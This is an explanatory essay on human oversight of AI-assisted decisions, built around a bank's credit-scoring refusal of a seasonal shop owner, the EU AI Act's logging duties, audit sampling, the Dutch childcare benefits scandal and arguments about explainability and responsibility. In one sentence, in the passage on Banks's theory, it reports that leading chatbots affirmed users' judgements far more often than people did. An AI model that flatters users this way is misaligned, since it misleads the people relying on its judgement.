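The most direct way to address the problem of many hands is to write down who does what. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone checks individual outputs and can override them before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, developers or technicians study results in aggregate and can retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts. One person can have several roles. The loan officer, for example, both uses the system and oversees it in real time.

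Their hiring example shows how the layers work together. An AI system transcribes applicants' video interviews and scores their suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A tool warns the hiring manager about a bad transcript, and she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician watches whether scores shift for whole groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem concerns fairness. Both can stop the system. The bank's officer could similarly report the misread winter income to a technician, who would check the scores of all seasonal businesses. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four fields, including air traffic control. This shows that people can use the template, but not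 that it leads to fewer wrong decisions.

A list of roles does not ensure that the people in them are able or willing to do the work. Democracies face a similar problem with officials, and deal with it partly by holding elections, separating powers and allowing appeals. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka calls this institutionalised distrust, and argues that it helps citizens to trust their institutions. Laux has applied the idea to AI oversight, mainly in the public sector. He wants organisations to justify their form of oversight, ideally by testing how well their reviewers perform, and to publish how it works. In his view, important decisions should involve more than one person, no oversight body should have unlimited powers, and affected people should be able to appeal. He also favours replacing external auditors from time to time, so that they are not lenient with a client in the hope of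 being hired again.

These measures have drawbacks. A new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning, and the members of a group may amplify each other's mistakes instead of correcting them. The AI Act requires two people to confirm matches in remote biometric identification, but Laux doubts that two are enough to gain much from pooling their judgement. He expects his principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against a lack of competence.

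*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) is mainly about competence. It argues that the quality of oversight depends less on the pairing of one person with one machine than on professionals' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, an officer learns to judge an unusual business largely by discussing cases with colleagues, and a precise-looking score may discourage her from asking them. Developers also need to study how officers work, and officers can help select data and monitor the model. This seems a plausible way to discover the problem with seasonal income, since an officer who knows the resort could tell the developers about it. However, there is little direct evidence. Banks cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, but credit scores don't affirm users'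 judgements in this way, so the finding doesn't carry over to them.

Laux's principles and Banks's theory are in tension, because close relationships may make people reluctant to criticise each other. A bank could reconcile the two by having officers and developers work closely together while keeping the auditors who judge them separate.

Loi and Spielkamp argue that auditors can examine a system on behalf of the public, which often lacks the time or skill to do so. Auditors must have the right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, although somebody else, such as a court, can hold the power to punish. Auditors must also answer for their own work. In 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector, they found plenty about documentation and testing, but little clarity about what auditors are entitled to know. Without such rights, they say, documentation and testing are only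 good quality control.

Their model fits public administration best, because the auditor's powers come from laws passed by elected legislators. Loi and Spielkamp think a private company that volunteers for an audit is accountable only if the audit improves both its control over its processes and its reputation, since people can punish the company mainly by taking their business elsewhere. Banks are easier to hold accountable than most companies, because their regulators have legal powers to question them. But even a thorough audit may establish only that the bank's oversight usually works, so someone has to check the shop owner's file to find out whether it worked in her case.

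## How does a supervisor examine a decision afterwards and attach consequences?

Suppose the credit manager takes the shop owner's file out of the archive. She is acting as a supervisor, someone who examines a decision and the reviewer's part in it after the decision has taken effect. She has to find out whether the bank should have refused the loan and whether the loan officer really checked the AI system's recommendation before following it.

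Such a review centres on the explanation, questions and judgement in Bovens's definition of accountability. In practice, something must also prompt the manager to open a particular file, she must secure the records before they change, and somebody must decide what follows from her findings.

### What starts a review

Most reviews begin with either a routine check or a complaint. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress oversees government agencies, calls these "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Congress patrols when it reads documents, commissions studies and holds hearings itself. It sets up a fire alarm when it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch agencies for it, such as access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court (Magazinnik, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, MIT lecture).

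A credit manager can review decisions routinely by reading twenty files a month, whether or not anyone has complained. She can also review them in response to a problem, such as when a shop owner writes to the bank to complain or an officer reports that the scores of seasonal businesses look wrong.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms to patrols because patrols are expensive and much of what they find doesn't interest voters. With alarms, interest groups pay for the monitoring, and legislators can step in where their constituents care and take the credit. On this view, a Congress that rarely patrols may still be overseeing its agencies well.

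Bank managers have similar reasons to wait for complaints, but this works less well for AI-assisted decisions, because somebody has to notice an error before complaining about it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for AI systems that generate text, points out that an organisation cannot explain or correct an output that it cannot recognise as wrong. A refused customer usually can't recognise the error either, so only checks that don't depend on complaints are likely to find many of these cases.

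Patrols have a weakness too, since officers can adapt to them. Magazinnik contrasts McCubbins and Schwartz with the political scientist Rachel Potter, who found their picture too hierarchical because agencies respond to their overseers' procedures and may turn them to their own advantage. Officers who know that the manager reads files on the first Monday of the month can save their best notes for that day. She should therefore choose files at random and without notice. She can also use an alarm to decide where to patrol. After one complaint from an ice cream seller, it makes sense to pull the files of other seasonal businesses.

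### Which records the supervisor needs

The manager should copy the records before she questions anyone. Software overwrites old data, and an officer who expects trouble may be tempted to improve her notes. For the shop owner's refusal, a reasonably complete set would look like this:

| Record | What the manager can establish with it |
|---|---|
| The application and documents as they stood that day | What the officer could have known |
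| The score, the cut-off for refusal and any explanation on the screen | What the system presented to her |
| The version of the model and its settings | Whether the bank can reproduce the score |
| The times at which she opened the file, viewed each document and decided | Whether she had a chance to check |
| Her reasons, in her own words, with the date | Why she agreed |
| Her other decisions and those of her team | Whether the case fits a pattern |
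| Training material, time limits and targets | What the bank contributed to the mistake |

Banks easily forget to record the model's version. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers change AI systems after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one that runs a week later. They were discussing text-generating systems, but a bank that recalibrates its scoring model every quarter has the same problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues also argue that setting the threshold in software that flags unsupported statements is an accountability decision, because it trades false alarms against missed errors, and that organisations should record why they chose it. The same applies to the score below which the bank's system recommends refusal.

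The officer's own reasons are the record that software is least likely to produce by itself. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend that screens for high-stakes decisions include a field where the person justifies the decision in her own words. For actions that an AI system carries out, they recommend recording the evidence it used, how uncertain it was and which rule authorised the action. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't test whether these records improve reviews. Officers can also fill a compulsory text field with copied sentences, which is one reason for supervisors to compare the notes in different files.

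### The AI Act's logging duties

Three articles of the EU AI Act will together require some of these records for high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems from December 2027.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor it after it goes on the market, and follow how it operates in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

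Six months is a short time to keep logs. If a customer complains two years after a refusal, as in the earlier example, a deployer outside finance could have lawfully deleted them. Banks will often have to keep them longer under the rules for their sector.

The Act is also more specific about the machine than about the person using it. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified the results. It sets no such minimum for credit scoring. A log could show that the system produced a score of 412 at 10:14 and that the bank refused the loan at 10:16, but not who read the file or why she agreed. The bank has to add that information itself if it wants to examine the human review as well as the software.

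### Reconstructing the decision and questioning the officer

With the records secured, the manager tries to see the case as the officer saw it. She brings up the screen as it looked that morning, with the low score and the graph of falling income. She leaves out everything the bank learned later, because hindsight will distort her view. Once she knows that the shop had an excellent summer, the refusal looks foolish, even if nothing in the file suggested that a good summer was coming.

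The manager can rerun the saved version of the model with one input changed, for example with the annual income spread evenly over twelve months. If the score rises sharply, the quiet winter probably caused the refusal. She can also give the application to a second officer without the score. If that officer would have granted the loan, the file contained enough reason to question the recommendation. One disagreement may only reflect a different tolerance for risk, so it is better to ask two or three colleagues.

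The manager then talks to the officer, starting with open questions: what did you look at, what worried you, and what would have changed your mind? If she begins by saying "I suppose the winter income decided it", the officer only has to agree. The manager then compares the answers with the log. If the officer says she studied last year's accounts but nobody opened that document, she has to explain the discrepancy. Even an honest officer may not be able to report accurately how she decided, which is a separate problem.

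Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers may lack time, evidence or authority, leaving human oversight in name only. If the officer says she had eight minutes and had never heard of the problem with seasonal income, the manager also has to question whoever set the time limit and whoever designed the training. At this bank, the manager set the limit herself, so somebody else should examine that part of the case.

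Last, the supervisor judges both whether the refusal was sound and whether the officer's check was adequate. The two judgments differ more often than one might expect. An officer can examine a file carefully and still follow a bad recommendation because a clerk entered somebody else's missed payments. Another can click "refuse" without reading anything and turn out to be right. A supervisor who looks only at outcomes will punish the first officer for bad luck and miss the second officer's failure to check.

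### How many files to check

The manager can learn little from a single file about how well the bank's oversight works in general. That requires numbers, and the simplest is the average time per decision. Suppose an officer approved 300 of the system's recommendations in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, she had an average of 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she cannot have properly checked most of them.

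The average can mislead, though. She may have spent 40 minutes on each of five difficult applications, which would leave about 57 seconds for each of the other 295. That could be sensible if the easy cases really were easy, so the manager should look at how the officer spread her time and what she did in the long cases.

To find faulty checks, the manager can draw files at random and examine them thoroughly. If a share *p* of a large number of files is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no faulty file is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding one, she needs to examine 59 files if 5% are faulty, 149 if 2% are, and 299 if 1% are. As a rule of thumb, the sample she needs is about three divided by the share she wants to detect.

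Many routine checks are much smaller. A manager who reads ten files has only a 40% chance of finding a fault that affects one file in twenty. If she finds no faults, she has learned very little, although her report to the board may say that she found no problems.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she spots only half of them, a 5% fault rate looks to her like 2.5%, and she needs 119 files instead of 59. A random sample can also miss a small group almost entirely. If seasonal businesses make up 3% of applications, a sample of 59 will contain about two of them. The manager would do better to sample separately from each group she has reason to worry about.

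### What the override rate leaves out

Banks may prefer to measure how often officers override the system, because that figure is easy to collect. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The officers override ten recommendations, eight of them correctly.

| | Officers followed it | Officers overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation wrong | 42 | 8 | 50 |
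| Recommendation right | 948 | 2 | 950 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The override rate is 1%, and four out of five overrides were correct. But the officers caught only eight of the 50 errors, or 16%, and introduced two new ones. The bank now has 44 wrong decisions instead of 50, so their review lowered the error rate only from 5% to 4.4%.

An override rate of 1% can accompany very different results. Ten overrides in 1,000 decisions could mean that the officers corrected every error the system made, or that they overrode ten correct outputs and made the results worse. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, since officers can raise it by overriding at random.

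To tell these situations apart, the manager has to know how many recommendations were wrong, and most of the wrong ones are among the 990 that nobody questioned. She would need to re-examine around 70 of those for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 42 missed errors, and many more to estimate their number. She also needs a workable definition of an error. The bank will never learn whether a refused customer would have repaid, so "wrong" can only mean that careful officers with the full file would have rejected the recommendation.

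Few organisations seem to examine decisions afterwards and attach consequences to them. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared measures of accountability in the studies they reviewed. Technical researchers measured errors and bias in the systems, but governance researchers did not measure oversight or redress.

### From findings to consequences

The consequences should depend on where the fault lay. If the refusal was unsound, the bank should first have an officer who has not seen the score decide the application again, and correct any false data so that the next application doesn't fail for the same reason. If the shop owner has lost a summer's income in the meantime, a new decision won't make up for it, so the bank may also owe her compensation. It may owe her a new decision and compensation even if no employee did anything wrong.

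Whether to discipline the officer depends on what the supervisor concludes about her check. If she had the time and training but ignored the accounts in front of her, she may deserve a warning. If she had neither, a warning would only lead her colleagues to write more cautious notes, and the bank has to change the time limit or the training instead.

When the fault lies in the system, correcting one file leaves the other unsound refusals in place. Suppose the manager finds three unsound refusals in a random sample of 59, and the bank has refused 2,000 applications with the same model. The best estimate is that about 100 of those refusals were unsound, but because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 280. The bank would have to look for the people affected and invite them to apply again. Until it has repaired the model, it can stop using it for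 seasonal businesses or suspend it altogether. During a suspension, however, officers decide without the system and will make mistakes of their own.

Regulators impose fines on the organisation. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine may persuade the bank's board to pay for better checks, but it doesn't give the shop owner a loan or a reason for the bank's decision.

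### Is it accountability if nobody can impose a sanction?

Some supervisors cannot do any of these things themselves. An ombudsman can investigate the complaint, question the officer and publish a critical report, but in many countries cannot order the organisation to do anything.

Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability but still counts ombudsmen as forums, partly because the consequences may come from someone other than the forum that examined the decision. An ombudsman or an audit office exposes the failure, parliament puts pressure on the minister, and the minister puts pressure on the heads of the agency. If parliament and the minister both act, the ombudsman's review is part of an accountability relation even though she has no power to punish.

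Others put less weight on sanctions. Novelli and colleagues observe that policymakers can sometimes leave out enforcement because oversight already supplies a similar remedy, as when an ombudsman monitors officials and recommends improvements. Accountability between states often lacks sanctions because no central government could impose them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* separates answering, debate and consequences, and argues that more of one need not mean more of the others. For example, an agency may explain itself in detail and face no consequences, or lose its powers after a hearing at which it said very little.

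This dispute is partly about words. What counts as a consequence is harder to settle. Bovens includes informal consequences, such as having to explain oneself on television. But if embarrassment is enough, almost any published report would qualify. It seems more useful to ask whether anyone who can change the decision has to respond to the findings. A bank is under real pressure if it must reply publicly to each of an ombudsman's recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. If it can file the report and carry on as before, the shop owner gets only a sympathetic hearing, which is roughly what happened to thousands of parents in the Netherlands.

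### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax office runs the scheme. In 2013 it began to use a risk classification model, which compared new applications with earlier correct and incorrect ones and gave each a score based on several dozen factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, and that the tax office suspended payments to the parents selected for this review.

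The civil servants who checked these applications received no information about why an application had a high risk score. They could still label a parent a fraudster for even the smallest error. A missing signature was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. The tax office also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, so it had a motive to reclaim as much as possible.

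Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax office frequently refused to let them see their files and took two years to deal with complaints. The parents didn't know that a model had selected them, so they could hardly complain about it.

The alarm came from people who dealt with many families. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax office was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, had lost their benefits, a pattern no single parent could have noticed.

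The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) received similar tip-offs in April and July 2017. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes its inquiry into how the tax office processed the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. When the authority first asked, the tax office replied by letter that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division admitted that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete.

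The authority then sent inspectors to the benefits division's offices in Utrecht, a step it might have taken two years earlier. On 25 April 2019 they demanded documents there, took statements from the director and from current and former staff, and looked at the computer systems themselves. They returned in January 2020. Such visits can show a supervisor what an organisation leaves out of its written replies. Between the visits, the inspectors sent further written questions, and when the answers were late, they set a deadline of 20 September 2019, as the Ministerie van Financiën's internal note *reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen* (2019) records.

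The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations of data protection law. The tax office had kept and used the second nationality of Dutch applicants without needing it. It had used nationality in the risk model, although less intrusive data would have been enough. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. Amnesty International reports that, in one instance, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The authority judged the use of nationality in the model and in the search for organised fraud discriminatory as well as unlawful.

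Amnesty International accepts those findings but thinks the authority applied the wrong standard to part of the case. The authority asked whether the tax office had meant to discriminate by ethnicity or could reasonably have foreseen it. Amnesty argues that the effect on people is what counts under human rights law, and that the model amounted to racial profiling by that test. The government replied that checking for Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This reply is hard to accept, because the result of that check changed people's scores.

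Several bodies examined the affair, and their powers made a great difference. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The government ignored him, which Amnesty International attributes partly to his report not being binding. By Bovens's account, the ombudsman's findings should have reached the minister through parliament. They eventually did, but parliament didn't appoint its committee of investigation until July 2020. That December the committee called the injustice unprecedented. The state secretary for finance promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, and in January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

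The legal consequences fell on the organisation. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that the data protection authority fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the tax office's use of data, €2.75 million. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the state secretary recalled that she had endorsed the authority's conclusions and left the authority to decide what should follow. The fine came more than four years after the first tip-off, and the ministry paid it with taxpayers' money. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax office, according to a January 2021 newspaper report cited by Amnesty International.

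Amnesty International calls the model a small part of the scandal, and a tax office with the same harsh rules and no software would still have ruined families over missing signatures. But selection by the model exposed people to those rules, and the people it selected were more likely to be foreigners. Risk profiling has continued since this case, and Amnesty International (2026) lists systems in Danish benefit fraud investigations and in the French procedure for residence permits.

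Repairing the damage took longer than admitting it. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. A parent whom the model had selected partly because she was not Dutch could claim compensation for being falsely accused of fraud. But when Amnesty International published its report in October 2021, she could not claim for the discriminatory selection itself unless officials had discriminated against her again while handling her case.

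## Why must the person who decides be able to explain the AI's recommendation?

In the Dutch benefits case, civil servants did not know why the model had flagged a family, and the parents could not find out what they had done wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) treats these as two separate failures. Someone who follows an AI recommendation she cannot explain does not know what she is doing, so she fails as a responsible decision-maker. She also fails the affected person, who is entitled to ask why. One of his examples is a banker who cannot explain why the AI recommends refusing credit.

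### Two ways to fail

Coeckelbergh assumes that only people can be responsible. An AI system can act or decide in some sense, but in his view it lacks free will and awareness, so it makes no sense to demand that it act voluntarily or knowingly. So when people hand a decision to a system, those who develop and use the system remain responsible.

He then turns to two conditions for responsibility in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the action originate in the person and that nobody forced her to do it. The knowledge condition requires that she know what she is doing. A loan officer meets the control condition if she really could have granted the loan, but the knowledge condition is harder to meet.

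Aristotle lists several things a person may be ignorant of when she acts, including whom she is acting on, what she is aiming at and what instrument she is using. The loan officer knows that she is refusing the shop owner a loan and that the aim is to spare the bank a loss. But she may not know her instrument, an item on the list that Coeckelbergh says philosophers often ignore. This ignorance is usually harmless, since a person can know what she is writing without knowing how her pen works. But a scoring system supplies part of the reason for the decision, so an officer who doesn't understand the score may not understand her own act. For example, if the score is low because of the shop's district, she is refusing the loan because of the shop's location without knowing it.

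Ignorance normally excuses people, but whether it excuses the officer depends on whether she should have known the reasons for the recommendation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, holds that a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident is responsible even if she had never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Loan officers plausibly have a similar duty to know why they refuse people. Coeckelbergh describes relying on a system one doesn't understand as morally problematic, and possibly as an attempt to offload responsibility. He adds that blaming users is not enough, and that someone has to help them gain the knowledge they lack.

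Decision-makers are also responsible to the people their decisions affect, who can rightly expect reasons. If those people cannot ask for themselves, others may ask on their behalf. The duty to give reasons is distinct from the duty to know what one is doing. An officer who understands perfectly why she refused an application, but declines to discuss it, fails only in her duty to give the applicant reasons.

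### Three answers to the refused applicant

Imagine that the shop owner asks why the bank refused her and the officer gives one of three answers.

"The system said so" is as inadequate an explanation as "my manager said so." The officer knows where the recommendation came from but not what counted against the application, so she cannot tell whether the applicant is a bad risk or a good customer who had a quiet winter. The shop owner learns nothing she could check or dispute.

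"The system is right 95% of the time" is better, because the officer now has some reason to trust her instrument. But the figure covers all the system's recommendations, and the shop owner wants to know about a refusal. For 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 95% could look like this:

| | System recommends the loan | System recommends refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 870 | 30 | 900 |
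| Would default | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 950 people, but 30 of the 110 applicants it recommends refusing, or 27%, would have repaid. In practice the bank doesn't know this percentage, because it cannot check whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Even if it did know, the officer would have to give all 110 applicants the same figure, which wouldn't tell the shop owner why the bank refused her application.

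An explanation such as "Your debt payments take 48% of your income and our limit is 40%" can satisfy both duties. Suppose the bank recorded an income of 5,000 a month and debt payments of 2,400. The officer knows the facts and the rule behind the refusal. The shop owner can check the figures and work out that she would qualify if her payments fell to 2,000 or her income rose to 6,000. She might also reply that 5,000 is her average for the winter half of the year and that her average for the whole year is 6,400. Her payments would then be 37.5% of her income, so the refusal was a mistake that nobody would have found without the explanation.

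The officer's answer must also be true. If the recommendation depended on the shop's district, and she followed it and then looked for a respectable figure to justify it, she has not explained the recommendation. Even a true answer doesn't show that 40% is a sensible limit, and an officer may apply that limit every day without being able to defend it.

The officer can answer without understanding the model if she calculated the 48% herself, applied the bank's limit and would have refused the loan whatever the score, because the score then played no part in her decision. So Coeckelbergh's argument, taken strictly, requires her to be able to explain the decision, and to explain the recommendation only as far as the decision depends on it.

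### Why the person's answer comes first

Computer scientists have developed many methods, called explainable AI, for finding out what drove a model's output. Coeckelbergh sees these methods only as a means of helping a human being answer the people affected, and he thinks the system has to be transparent enough for her to do so.

He frames it this way partly because he assumes that only people can really give reasons. He also draws on research showing that explanation is a social activity, in which people select what seems relevant and adapt it to what they think the other person believes. They neither give nor expect a complete chain of causes. A ranked list of 200 variables might describe the model accurately but be useless to the shop owner. An officer who knows that the shop owner is worried about her winter income can tell her whether it mattered to the decision.

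This makes the technical task easier, because nobody has to explain everything that contributed to a score. Coeckelbergh thinks we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than we ask of anyone else. But the officers' task becomes harder, because they must be willing and trained to imagine what applicants will ask. Coeckelbergh also suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need. A bank could buy a system that gives excellent explanations and still fail its customers if its officers merely pass those explanations on.

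### Is anyone responsible at all?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns from data can behave in ways that its makers did not program and its operators cannot control. If responsibility requires control, and the machine cannot be responsible either, then nobody is responsible for the harm it does. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which some people are responsible but are hard to identify.

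Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain why it would matter if no one were responsible for such a decision. In their example, a company's AI system rejects April, a Black job applicant, because of her race and gender. If others can fairly blame someone for the decision, that person has an incentive to be careful. April should also be able to demand that somebody admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. Without a responsible person, she would be in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though many people helped to set up the system that harmed her. Baum and colleagues therefore want more than answerability, because they think April should have someone she can justly resent as well as an explanation.

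Baum and colleagues doubt that developers or managers can always be held responsible when an AI system goes wrong. A well-tested system may fail only when unusual features coincide. Developers often lack the data on protected characteristics, such as sexual orientation, that they would need to test for bias. Even the least biased system anyone could build may treat a few people unfairly without its makers having been negligent. Baum and colleagues therefore often want a person to make the final decision.

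A company can have a human in the loop and still have nobody who is directly responsible for discrimination. Suppose Herbert, the human resources manager, rejects April on the recommendation of an accredited system that he has good reason to trust. He knows that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her. Similarly, someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour, through a fault she could not have foreseen, knows only that she is turning on a light.

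*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the idea that a loss of control creates a gap in responsibility. In one example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car at that moment, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, managers who introduce a scoring model know it will lead to some wrongful refusals, even if they cannot predict which. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but argues that a gap need not be a disaster. A programmer may be able to fix a fault without anyone taking the blame, and people can affirm a victim's worth without blaming anyone, as they do at a funeral.

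For lending, this view is mostly convincing, because unfair refusals are a well-known risk of scoring models and a bank can hardly call them unforeseeable. It also weakens part of Coeckelbergh's case. The driver doesn't have to understand how seizures work to be responsible for the accident, so an officer who knows that the model makes mistakes may be responsible for a refusal she cannot explain. But the shop owner would still not know why she was refused, and the officer or the bank owes her an explanation however the dispute over the gap is settled.

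### When the officer and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues think that a lack of reasons is most harmful when the person and the system disagree. In a second version of their example, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April among the best three. She has good grades and relevant experience, and she speaks a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three and gives no reason. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so it would be arbitrary to follow either the system or his own judgment.

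One could object that when the person and the system disagree, the person should trust whichever has the better record. Suppose there are only two options and their errors are independent. If the system gets a share *s* of cases right and the person gets a share *h* right, then the system is right in *s*(1 − *h*) / [*s*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *s*)] of their disagreements. With 90% for the system and 80% for the person, the system is right in 69% of them.

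Baum and colleagues admit that a known track record can make it reasonable to defer to the AI. They reply that the person's record may be equally good, in which case the AI has a 50% chance of being right when the two disagree, and that for tasks like hiring it is often hard to establish a record at all. Even if the AI's chance were 69%, a person who always deferred would be wrong in nearly a third of the disagreements, and reasons might help her identify those cases. But Baum and colleagues go too far when they call a recommendation pointless if the person agrees with it. With the same figures, two independent assessments that agree are right 97% of the time, more often than either is alone.

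Baum and colleagues propose that AI systems give reasons much as a human adviser would. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A normative reason is a fact that really counts for or against an action, while a motivating reason is whatever the decider relied on, whether or not it was true. They want the system to display its motivating reasons so that the officer can check them against the facts. She may find that the recommendation rests on a factual claim she disputes, for example because the system counted missed payments that belong to another customer. Or she may accept the facts but weigh them differently, for example if the system counts a shop's low earnings last winter against it and she considers them normal for a seaside resort.

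For this purpose, an explanation has to identify which facts the system used, whether each counted for or against the recommendation, how strongly it counted, and whether one fact cancelled another. Baum and colleagues are therefore not satisfied with counterfactual explanations, such as "with a higher winter income, the system would have recommended the loan". The shop owner learns from this what would have changed the result, but not whether her low winter income counted against her or merely stopped her good summer from counting in her favour. An officer might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

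### Can a machine supply its real reasons?

Many models don't work through reasons that a person could read off. Baum and colleagues grant that a system may have no reasoning process in the relevant sense, or one too complicated for people to follow. They suggest approximating the reasoning. An existing method called LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and shows which features mattered most there. It might show, for example, that an image classifier labelled a photograph "wolf" because there was snow in it, which would be a bad reason for the label.

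However, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues, whose paper HealthExec summarises, point out that the opaque model still makes the decision, not the approximation used to explain it. Durán and Jongsma (2021) add in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that the explaining program may itself leave out relevant variables or create misleading clusters, and that a user who cannot inspect it has only moved her trust from one opaque program to another.

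*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. For a loan officer, the value of such an explanation depends largely on how she uses it. If it indicates that winter income drove the score, she can check the accounts to see whether that income is really falling. She then has her own reason for her decision, and the explanation's roughness matters less. If she copies the explanation into the refusal letter, she may unknowingly give the shop owner a false reason.

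### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misplaced, and their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked justified prescribing them. Explanations can even do harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for many years on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations were as effective. On this view, a bank that chooses an explainable model over a more accurate one accepts worse decisions in exchange for a plausible explanation.

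Durán and Jongsma defend medical AI with a theory of this kind, computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had earlier set out for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Developers can gather evidence of reliability by comparing the results with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking that they are not an artefact of the model's simplifications. The system's past successes and failures and the judgement of experts are also evidence. A hospital could then trust the chemotherapy doses that an AI system calculates without seeing how the system arrived at them. Doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose inner workings they cannot fully explain.

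This is a serious objection to the claim that an officer who cannot explain a score doesn't know what she is doing. If independent tests show that the score is reliable for businesses like this one, she knows something important about it, and arguably enough to rely on it. But a model trained on data from people with monthly salaries may have an excellent record overall and a poor one for ice cream shops. Banks also find it harder to establish a record than hospitals, where doctors can see whether a drug worked.

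Durán and Jongsma themselves do not say that reliability justifies action. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction, so it cannot settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors need to explain to patients what the recommended treatments imply, rather than how the algorithm works.

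Lending involves the same step from prediction to action. A 20% risk of default does not by itself mean the bank should refuse the loan. The bank could lend less, ask for security or charge more, and the officer can explain why it did none of these even if the 20% came from a model that nobody understands. But one difference from medicine favours Coeckelbergh. A patient usually wants what the doctor wants and can decline the treatment, whereas the shop owner's interests partly conflict with the bank's and she cannot opt out of a refusal. She therefore has more reason to ask where the 20% came from, and "our tests show that it is reliable" will be a complete answer only if she has no grounds to think that her case is unusual.

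### Human reasons are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that we hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. Human decisions about who will repay a loan often rest on hunches and first impressions. The paper quotes a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven, dishevelled one. The credit checker may not know that the applicant's appearance influenced him and may sincerely give another reason. If we let people like him decide, it seems unfair to reject a machine for being opaque.

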